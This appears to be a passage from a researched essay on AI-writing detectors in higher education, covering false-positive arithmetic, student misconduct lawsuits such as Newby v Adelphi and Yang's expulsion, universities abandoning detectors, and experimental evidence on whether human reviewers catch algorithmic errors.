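In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. Those students then face a false positive rate of at least 75% (0.80 − 0.05), so the rate across all students is at least 7.5%. If 10,000 honest students each submit one essay, that means at least 750 false accusations on average. If the university instead caps the rate at 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

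The proof is sound, but nobody has measured how many students write as much like AI as Garland's example assumes. Garland chose the example's values to produce error rates like those reported in earlier studies. Garland also cites an estimated distance of 0.2 to 0.4 between human writing in general and text from older GPT-3 models, and infers that some individuals could plausibly be within 0.1. The paper's appendix weakens this inference, because it shows that the average student is at least as far from AI as the pooled group is. The bad results of 2023 don't prove that the styles overlap either, because a weak detector can confuse two kinds of writing that a better one separates easily.

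The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer distance from a detector's results. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged all 297 AI passages written from a basic prompt. If an author's distance from that kind of text had been 0.05, Pangram should also have flagged about 95% of the author's own passages. It flagged none by any of the 99 authors. Students may write more like AI than established authors do, but the results on student work from before ChatGPT show no sign of it.

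When human and AI texts are equally common, Schnell gives the smallest average error any detector can achieve as (1 − d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts. This error is zero only if no text could come from both sources. A two-sentence definition of photosynthesis could come from either, so some false accusations are unavoidable in principle, though the rate could be tiny for long essays. Garland's result applies only to judgements on a single finished text. Schnell suggests asking the student to explain or extend her argument, which produces evidence that the text does not contain.

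### Forty honest essays

Even a low false positive rate per essay adds up over a degree. If a student hands in 40 honest essays and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁴⁰, where *f* is the false positive rate.

| False positive rate per essay | Chance of at least one flag in 40 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

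At a 1% false-positive rate, a third of honest students would face at least one false flag before graduating, and about 6% would face two or more.

The errors are probably not independent, because the same person writes all 40 essays. In an extreme case, 2% of students write so plainly that the detector flags half of their essays, and it never flags anyone else. The average rate is still 1%, but each of those students can expect about 20 false flags. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. Students also differ in how many short or formulaic assignments they write, and a software update can change the results for many of them at once.

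This affects how a university should interpret a second flag. If errors were independent and occurred 1% of the time, the chance of a detector wrongly flagging two particular essays would be one in 10,000, so two flags would be strong evidence of cheating. For a student in the 2% who write plainly, the chance is one in four. A tutor who sees her flagged again may conclude that she cheats habitually, when the detector has only made the same mistake about her style twice.

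### Nothing to compare the essay with

Plagiarism software finds passages that match an existing document and identifies that document. The student can open it and argue that she quoted it with a citation, that the phrase is common, or that the other document copied hers. A tutor can then compare the two texts and decide.

AI detectors cannot show a source for the text they flag. Requarth points out in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that tools like Pangram do not search a database of AI text for a match, and suggests thinking of them as an "AI best guesser". Turnitin highlights the sentences it attributes to AI, but the highlighting adds no evidence that AI wrote them. A student therefore has no match to dispute and has to show how she wrote the essay, using drafts, notes or a version history that she may not have kept.

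A second detector may not settle whether AI wrote a text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports a comparison of Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero disagreed on 118 of them, and in 108 of those cases, Pangram had labelled the article AI and GPTZero had not. A student with a favourable second result still has to persuade her tutor to trust that detector over the first. If she runs her essay through the same detector months later, its maker may have changed the software.

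Her own earlier writing could help more. If the detector flags an essay she wrote by hand in a supervised exam, that is good evidence that it mistakes her style for AI writing. If it clears the essay, her case is no stronger, because even a detector that sometimes makes this mistake will usually get a single essay right. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that Turnitin itself warns against using its result as the only basis for action against a student.

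## Students accused on a detector score

If a detector score shouldn't be the only basis for punishing a student, the university needs other evidence. Its rules usually require it to show that misconduct is more likely than not. But the same university accuses, investigates and decides, and a finished essay contains little evidence of how the student wrote it. Universities have therefore often asked students for that evidence.

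### Newby: guilty unless he objected twice

Orion Newby started at Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, in August 2024. He has autism and had joined a support programme there for autistic students. That November he handed in an essay on world civilisation, which he had written with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero.

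According to the judge's later decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Oelze reported Newby to Michael Lacombe, the official in charge of academic integrity. The report cited the score and said that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar but can also write text. Newby denied that any AI had written the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own, and he told Lacombe that both had put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

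Two weeks later Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or the university would block his registration. Oelze, who had expected Lacombe's team to reach its own decision, emailed Newby that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby had replied on the day of the accusation, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency found fraud when people did not reply. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who turned him down two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and found it good enough.

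Newby went to court in July 2025. New York judges leave private universities wide discretion over discipline and annul a finding only if the university acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, or did not substantially follow its own rules. At that stage the student has to show that the university behaved unreasonably, and the university no longer has to show that the student cheated.

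Marber annulled the finding on 28 January 2026, for these reasons:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else rested, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason".
- Adelphi's code of conduct entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, and he did not get one.
- The code also promised a meaningful hearing and a decision on the balance of the evidence, but Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
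- Lacombe had decided both the case and the appeal, which made the right to appeal worthless.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She did not rule on whether Turnitin's score was accurate or whether Newby had written the essay.

The weakest part of the ruling is its reliance on Oelze's email. He criticised the procedure and suggested that Newby write back to say the essay was his own, but he did not say that he had changed his mind. The ruling's point about ignored evidence is stronger and more useful to other students. A favourable result from a free detector is still weak evidence, though, because the tool may also classify a lot of AI text as human. A university could satisfy the ruling by considering the result and explaining why it was unconvinced. The judgment comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

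### Yang: expelled on the graders' judgement

Five days later, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a far harsher penalty, the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics. In August 2024, Yang took an exam that allowed course materials but banned AI tools. Four graders suspected that AI had written one section. According to the Minnesota Daily, the student newspaper, they noticed an acronym that did not appear in the preparatory reading. They also gave ChatGPT the exam questions and compared its answers with Yang's. One professor called the similarities "extremely unlikely to be coincidental". A detector rated the section 89% likely to be AI-written and the other questions less than 30%.

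Yang sent a 35-page denial. The university offered him a choice between expulsion and a formal hearing, and he chose the hearing. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, describes a much fuller procedure than Adelphi's. An advocate represented Yang, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. Without relying on the detector, the panel unanimously found that Yang had more likely than not used AI. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in his testimony.

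The appeal court asked whether the university had followed its own procedures and whether substantial evidence supported the finding, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept it. Because Minnesota is a public university, Yang could also rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which does not bind private universities like Adelphi. The court found that he had received months of notice and a full hearing. A federal judge had already dismissed a separate suit. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge found nothing to show that the expulsion lacked a rational basis or had an improper motive.

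None of these tests required a judge to decide whether Yang had cheated, and the evidence deserved closer scrutiny than the tests allow. A resemblance to ChatGPT's answer counts against a student only if honest answers resemble it much less. Students who learned the same framework from the same course may well organise an answer as ChatGPT does. Showing graders Yang's answers among other students', without names, would test whether they still single out his. Yang also alleged that one professor had edited the ChatGPT answer before sharing it, for instance by cutting a summary paragraph. A court filing in his suit against her called the changes trivial.

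Experts also mistook human writing for AI writing at least 4% of the time in research cited in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors at Washington State University. But Yang could at least question his graders in front of the people deciding his case, which a student cannot do with Turnitin.

### Doe: compared with her own outline

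In February 2026 an undergraduate sued the University of Michigan over a finding that she had used AI to write course papers. The university had put her on disciplinary probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and says instructors mistook the formal, meticulous writing style associated with these conditions for AI writing. According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a list kept by a company that sells essay help, her complaint names no commercial detector.

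According to Hoodline's *U-M 'Chatbot' Crackdown Backfires as Ann Arbor Student Sues to Save Diploma* (2026), her complaint instead says an instructor fed her own outlines and feedback into an AI system and used the output for comparison. If that is what happened, it was a bad test, because two essays written from one outline will make the same points in the same order, whoever wrote them. The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* also reports her claim that she offered proof of her own work and the university overruled it.

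No court has yet reviewed the finding itself. In May 2026 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, an order that would have protected the student while the case went on, and in July refused to let her sue as "Jane Doe". Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reproduces the ruling, under which courts presume that proceedings are open and a person who wants anonymity must show that her case is exceptional. Her fear for a future career as a physician did not count. She can therefore try to clear her name in court only if she is publicly identified as a student accused of cheating.

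GradPilot lists six American lawsuits over AI accusations, including two against schools. When the list was last updated, one student had clearly won, schools had won two cases, three were pending, and no court had ruled a detector unlawful. The pending case against Yale may come closest to testing a detector's legality, because the university suspended a business student after GPTZero flagged his final exam. The student, a non-native English speaker, responded by running the Yale president's writing through the same tool.

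### Australian Catholic University: notes and search histories

Most accused students never go before a judge, and much of what happens to them happens before any finding. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an investigation for Australia's public broadcaster ABC, Bergin (2025) found that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. If the total and the dismissal rate are both roughly right, it dismissed around 1,500 cases. Some of those students may have been guilty, since a university should also dismiss a case when the evidence is weak.

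One student, Madeleine, received her accusation by email during her final nursing placement. The university took six months to clear her, and during that time her transcript showed "results withheld", which she believes is part of why she missed out on a graduate position. Another student, who was training as a paramedic, faced a report that attributed 84% of an essay to AI. The student sent the university dozens of pages of evidence and asked for more evidence in return, but the university sent back the same essay without the highlighting.

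Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories. "They're not police," the paramedic student said, but anyone facing the cost of repeating a unit would hand over what they asked for. A search history can reveal illnesses, debts or a job hunt, and it proves little about an essay. The university says it no longer asks for search histories. It also says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the sole evidence, but documents the ABC obtained suggest it regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone.

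Waiting and uncertainty do harm even if the student is cleared. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports on a study of how formal misconduct investigations affected students, drawing on a 2024 survey at two Australian universities. Some of the students investigated were presumably guilty, but a process that causes such distress ought at least to be quick.

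### England and Wales: who has to prove authorship

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), an ombudsman. Under its guidance on disciplinary procedures, the university bears the burden of proof, and a student should not have to disprove an allegation. In July 2025 the OIA published six cases on AI. It also told universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students and those whose first language is not English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025).

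In one case summarised in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva, an oral examination on the work. It gave a mark of zero because the student had not shown a good understanding of the work or that they had written it. The student objected that a long time had passed since the submission. The OIA found the complaint justified. The university's reasons put the burden of proof on the student, because failing to prove authorship is not the same as having used AI.

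An oral examination can still produce good evidence. In one case, a student told the examiners in a viva that AI had helped to write the dissertation, and the OIA decided against the student. The university's submission form had asked about any AI use, and the student had declared none. The university had an admission and a clear rule, so it did not need a detector to prove its case.

The OIA still receives few complaints about AI, according to its *Casework note*. That may mean universities mostly get these cases right, but a student who has lost a term to an accusation may also prefer resitting the module to making a complaint.

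### Proving that you wrote it

The best evidence for a student is usually the version history that programs such as Google Docs save automatically. It shows whether an essay grew over several evenings, with deleted sentences and reordered paragraphs, or arrived in a single paste. GradPilot gives the example of William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, who used his Google Docs history in 2023 to clear himself of an accusation based on GPTZero.

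Version history is imperfect evidence of who wrote an essay. Someone can retype a chatbot's essay slowly and add corrections to make it look like their own work. An honest student who writes on paper, works offline or pastes a finished draft into a clean file can end up with a history that looks like a cheat's. Drafts and notes have the same problem, and a university may give them little weight. In another case from the OIA, Turnitin had flagged a postgraduate's essay, and the university also alleged that it contained invented references. The student supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay, but the university still upheld the allegation and gave an overall fail for the module.

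As more students keep records of their work, an accused student without any is in a worse position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 100 students, that 50 of them are honest, and that one in ten of the cheats can fake convincing records.

| Honest students who kept a history | Flagged students without one | Share of those who are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 honest, 45 cheats | 47% |
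| 70% | 15 honest, 45 cheats | 25% |

A student who wrote her essay in a notebook did the same thing in both rows. In the first, a panel can infer almost nothing from her missing history. In the second, the missing history makes her look three times as likely to be guilty as innocent. A panel that treats it as suspicious is reasoning correctly about the group, but it will still punish some honest students for keeping poor records.

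So every student has extra work to do, long before any accusation. She has to write everything in one program, keep each draft until the marks are final, and be careful about using a grammar checker. Robodebt claimants were similarly asked for payslips from years earlier, but students now know they may need their records. This isn't much work for a student who has her own laptop and types all her drafts, but it is harder for one who shares a computer or whose disability affects how she plans her work.

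An oral defence requires no records, and it tests whether the student understands the submitted work. It works best within days of the deadline. It can still mislead, because a student who used AI heavily may have studied the text well enough to discuss it, and an honest student may freeze. In another OIA case, an autistic student gave the university planning notes for an essay but could not attend the panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, found misconduct and gave a mark of zero.

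### Switching detectors off

The Australian Catholic University stopped showing staff Turnitin's AI percentage in March 2025, first as a pilot. Its notice to staff, *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025), still required lecturers to report suspected AI use, but with other supporting evidence.

Washington State University cancelled its detector in February 2026. According to Davis's memo, Turnitin had checked 148,547 pieces of work in the autumn of 2024, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean up to about 1,485 wrong flags. The memo also reports that in a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025, the board cleared the student because the instructor had submitted only the detector's result.

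The university had already banned instructors from relying on a detector alone. Under the WSU Office of the Provost's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, the instructor decides whether misconduct is more likely than not, and a board hears the case only if the student appeals. The boards could therefore enforce the ban only for students who appealed. Students who accepted the instructor's finding, perhaps because the penalty was small, kept it on their record even if it rested on a detector score alone. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a Houston student also overturned an F on appeal.

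Other universities have kept a detector but limited how its score can be used. The University of Melbourne tells staff they must consider additional evidence before they report a student, according to the student magazine Farrago. Advocates at the university's student union recall allegations in 2023 based solely on a score and say that reforms in 2025 improved matters. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) found that some South African universities had dropped detectors and many refused to treat a result as conclusive.

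Some universities are leaving or reviewing Turnitin for reasons that go beyond its AI detector. Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in not renewing their contracts, amid doubts about how the whole service is adapting to AI. *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that University College London is reviewing its use of Turnitin because of worries about AI training.

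The more thorough change is to stop judging authorship from a finished text. Students who write an essay under supervision don't need a version history to prove it is theirs. The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two "lanes". In one, the university secures the conditions, for example through supervision, so it knows who did the work. In the other, students may use AI. The university's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) presents this framework as an answer to accusations that leave students with the burden of proof. In the United States, professors have moved writing into the classroom, and the law firm Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* notes that sales of "blue books", the paper booklets for handwritten exams, have risen significantly.

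### The case for keeping them

Supervised assessment is expensive for students who study online and impractical for dissertations. After Washington State's decision, lecturers objected on the university's faculty forum, in *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. Some had used the score only as a reason to look further, such as by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. They pointed out that the memo mostly criticised a use the university already prohibited. They also worried about workload, because the university was promoting AI products while taking away a tool for spotting their misuse.

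The amount of AI writing strengthens their case. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin's figures for work submitted in Australia between October 2025 and April 2026. The software found some AI use in 53.6% of submissions and more than 80% AI text in 10%. If Turnitin gives that high a score to fewer than 1% of honest essays, as its published error rate implies, then wrong flags make up less than 1% of all submissions, and more than nine out of ten flags are right. (If the 10% refers only to the submissions with some AI use, the figure is still above 80%.) This estimate does not require guessing how many students cheat, but it depends on Turnitin's own error rate, and it is an average. A flag is much less reliable for a student whose style the detector repeatedly misclassifies.

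Banning detectors doesn't end accusations. The graders in Minnesota and the instructor in Michigan both acted on their own reading and a chatbot's output. A lecturer's hunch has no published false positive rate, and it may well do the most harm to students who write in a second language. A good detector with a strict threshold could protect some of these students if a low score counts in a student's favour as readily as a high score counts against them.

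A detector score is therefore defensible only as a reason for a prompt and friendly conversation, with no mark withheld in the meantime. Even this burdens an honest student, as a benefits review burdens a claimant who has declared everything correctly. It also works only if the lecturer judges the essay independently of the score. A lecturer who has just seen a score of 98% may reread the essay, take stiff phrasing and an odd reference as confirmation, and then report them as the additional evidence that the rules require.

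## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Most institutions that rely on automated evidence say that a person makes the final decision. An officer checks the camera image, a caseworker reviews the flagged claim, and a lecturer decides whether to report the student Turnitin flagged. This protects an innocent person only if the reviewer notices the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether officials, judges, mock jurors and teachers do so, with mixed results. Reviewers seldom approve everything the machine sends them, but they often overrule it when it is right, and adding a reviewer has not reliably made decisions more accurate.

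### Relying too much and relying too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the aid despite evidence that it deserves trust. Automation bias hurts people whom a machine has wrongly flagged, while algorithm aversion hurts those it has rightly cleared, such as a student whose tutor ignores a good detector's low score because the prose sounds stiff.

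Both definitions depend on how often the machine is right. Reviewers who uphold 98 of 100 flags trust the machine far too much if 40 of the flags are wrong, and about the right amount if two are. An agency that publishes only the share of flags its staff overturn therefore reveals little about how well they review them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both errors among 1,592 members of the public and a smaller group of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. These percentages are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so both groups followed incorrect advice at a higher rate in the trials where they received it. Which error is more common depends partly on how often the researchers made the advice correct.

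### Officials and advice that fits a stereotype

In 2023, public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants judged a teacher after seeing a prediction of her performance that contradicted the other evidence about her. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's.

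The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. If officials in the Dutch benefits office had behaved this way, their manual checks would have removed wrong flags from Dutch parents more often than from parents of foreign descent.

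The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal and suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the public in training and experience, which could explain the result too. They may also behave better in a survey than when handling real cases under time pressure.

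In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed its advice when it matched their own professional intuition. Explanations of the advice had no effect on their trust. Such officers will reject some bad recommendations but accept a wrong flag on someone they already suspected.

Evidence from real cases is somewhat more encouraging. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of American caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That may be sensible, since a middling score carries little information, but it means that a family with a very high score gets the least independent scrutiny.

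A technical fault at an American child-protection hotline made its risk tool display some wrong scores, which accidentally tested whether staff notice errors. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. A tutor who has only an essay and its detector score cannot make such a comparison.

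### A risk score for the bail judge

The best evidence on judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). At a bail hearing there, the judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or requires a cash deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula then recommends one of the two options. The judge received this recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

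| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing a formula's recommendation changed a judge's decision in only about one case in eighteen. He agreed with the formula in three cases out of four when he saw its recommendation, but he agreed in 70% of cases without seeing it, so most of that agreement was not deference. Although the formula was much harsher than he was, seeing its advice did not make him require cash bail more often overall.

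Measuring accuracy is harder, because nobody can know whether a person who had to pay bail would have offended if released without it. Randomisation makes a comparison possible, because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would not have offended. If the judge released more of those people without bail in one group, he wrongly required it from fewer of them. By this test, the recommendation did not improve his decisions. Following the formula automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash from people who would not have offended.

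Other research on judges is less rigorous but mostly fits this picture. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, finds modest effects, frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. It cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, where the recommendations lost influence over time and judges departed from them towards longer sentences for Black defendants. An earlier analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment where courts used such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

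Angelova and colleagues, also in the review, studied 62 bail judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were more likely to detain people whose cases had aggravating circumstances that the algorithm did not take into account. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such addresses predicted misconduct poorly.

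The Wisconsin judge did better than the formula, but laboratory studies give a different result. In an experiment by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted reoffending better than people who did not, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. The results probably differ because laboratory participants usually see only the facts the algorithm has already used, while a judge has the police report and the defendant in front of him. The tools differ too, so neither result settles how a judge would do against a better tool.

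*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses this evidence to assess 41 policies that require human oversight, and concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, point to the human reviewer and blame that person when something goes wrong. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, present evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

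In the Wisconsin trial, a conscientious judge who could override the recommendation did not make better decisions with it, which supports Green's main point. The hotline workers are evidence against the stronger claim that people cannot catch a machine's errors, but Green's remedy does not depend on that claim. He would require the agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors, and if they do, it should be able to show this with a similar trial. Without that requirement, the person flagged has to prove that the review failed in her case, usually without knowing what the reviewer looked at.

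### Jurors and the expert's machine

Much less is known about jurors. In one American experiment, mock jurors read testimony from a firearms examiner, who in some versions had used an algorithm to compare marks on bullets. Nearly everyone rated the evidence as highly reliable, credible and scientific whether or not the examiner had used the algorithm. The ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they could hardly have shown a difference. Jurors may trust forensic testimony whatever the method, but ratings given when nobody's liberty is at stake are a crude measure of that trust.

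Telling jurors a method's error rate seems to help when they start out trusting the method. The law professor Brandon Garrett and two colleagues gave 897 online participants written testimony about either a fingerprint match or a voice comparison. Disclosing the error rate reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint cases but had no clear effect in the voice cases, where participants were already sceptical. People probably trust breath analysers and speed cameras as they do fingerprints, so disclosing the error rate would probably help a defendant more in those cases than in cases involving an unfamiliar tool.

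Cross-examination and instructions from the judge are the traditional safeguards, but there is little evidence that they correct misplaced trust in machines. In a recent experiment, cross-examining a firearms expert lowered ratings of guilt and of the expert's scientific credibility, but the ratings came from language models acting as jurors. Lower ratings alone would also not show that a safeguard works, because jurors should become more doubtful when the evidence is weak and stay confident when it is strong. An experiment has to include both kinds of evidence to test that.

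Instructions can backfire if jurors do not understand them. The University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) reports that mock jurors given complex legal language were more likely to vote guilty and less confident in their own performance. A warning about a machine's false positive rate would therefore need to use plain words, such as "this device wrongly flags one in every hundred innocent people."

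### Teachers, wrong grades and suspicious essays

A student wrongly accused by an automated system needs a teacher who will correct the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct wrong grades. Each teacher saw a student's answers with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI system, and then gave their own grade. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. A list marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the right grade.

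When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 if it was attributed to an AI system. After adjusting for subject and county, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers seem to have taken the AI's strictness as a sign of competence. Younger and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grade, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

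The AI label had a smaller effect than the wrong grade itself. Even when the grade appeared under a colleague's name, with the answers already marked, teachers on average left almost half of the three-point error in place. An appeal panel that begins with another person's finding may have much the same problem.

Goulas and colleagues contradict Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on whether people give a machine special deference, since the Dutch participants gave an algorithm's unfavourable prediction no extra weight. The studies differ in country, task and date (the Dutch experiments came before ChatGPT), and it is not yet clear which of these differences matters. Both studies used invented cases, and no student would have received the Greek teachers' grades. The Greek teachers also had a list of correct answers, which made their task easier than real marking, though teachers might try harder for a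 student they know.

Recognising AI writing is a different task, and many teachers do it badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews experiments on this and describes one in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German academic theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, mistaking more than a third of the human texts for AI. In another, seven university instructors did little better than chance at telling machine-written questions from ones written by students.

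Suppose a detector flags 100 essays, 20 of them honest, and a lecturer as accurate as those 63 judges each one without being swayed by the flag. She upholds about 46 of the 80 correct flags and about 7 of the 20 wrong ones. Her review reduces the share of honest students among those accused from 20% to about 14%, but it also clears about 34 students who used AI. If she simply trusts the detector, all 20 honest students face a penalty. If the detector is one of the better ones and only one of the 100 flags is wrong, her review has about a two in three chance of clearing that student, but it also clears 42 or 43 who used AI. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on the penalty, and she can't judge that without knowing the error rates of both the detector and her own reading.

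Experience may improve these figures. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites research in which people who regularly use language models for writing were significantly better at recognising AI text, even when it had been paraphrased. Reviewers also vary a good deal. In the experiment in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, most of the admissions officers who rated 50 human and 50 AI essays gave the AI essays higher scores for likely AI authorship. One officer gave nearly every essay a 2 out of 6, and so would rarely accuse an honest applicant but would be no use as a check on a detector.

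### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can also go wrong by treating her own impression and the machine's result as separate evidence when they come from the same source. Suppose AI wrote one in ten of a class's essays, so the odds that it wrote any given essay are 1 to 9. Stiff phrasing is three times as common in AI essays as in students' own, and a flag from the detector is nine times as common. A lecturer who sees both the stiff phrasing and the flag multiplies the odds by 3 and by 9 and gets 27 to 9, a 75% chance that AI wrote the essay. But if the stiff phrasing triggered the flag, her impression adds nothing to it, and the odds are 9 to 9, or 50%.

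Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists mistakenly treated their own reading and an AI system's prediction as independent. The radiologists also gave the AI's prediction too little weight, an example of algorithm aversion among experts. On average, seeing the prediction did not improve their performance, but having contextual information about the patient did.

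That result suggests that reviewers should be asked to look at evidence the machine has not processed, such as a student's drafts or a claimant's payslips. A second look at the same essay or photograph adds little.

### Remedies that experiments have tested

Feedback on accuracy has the clearest support. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one AI had written. About half learned after each answer whether they were right. The feedback group became more accurate and better at judging when they were likely to be wrong. Participants without feedback made most of their errors when they felt most confident.

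Lecturers usually lack such feedback because they seldom learn whether a student they suspected had used AI. Benefit caseworkers have the same problem when a referral counts as correct because a document is missing. Institutions could provide feedback by mixing in cases they already know the answer to, such as essays written under supervision.

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's output keeps it from shaping their first impression, but they may then ignore it. In one laboratory study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. Deciding first therefore suits reviewers with good judgement, but it preserves the mistakes of those who are much less accurate than the machine.

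Warnings appeal to lawmakers because they cost little. According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), the EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, doubts that awareness is enough. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she argues that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail, and her team is developing training for teachers. Awareness may have been enough for the Dutch civil servants, but few warnings have as much effect as a national scandal.

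*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took more work. An agency that lets staff uphold a flag with one click but requires a written justification to cancel it can expect fewer cancellations, whatever its policy on human review.

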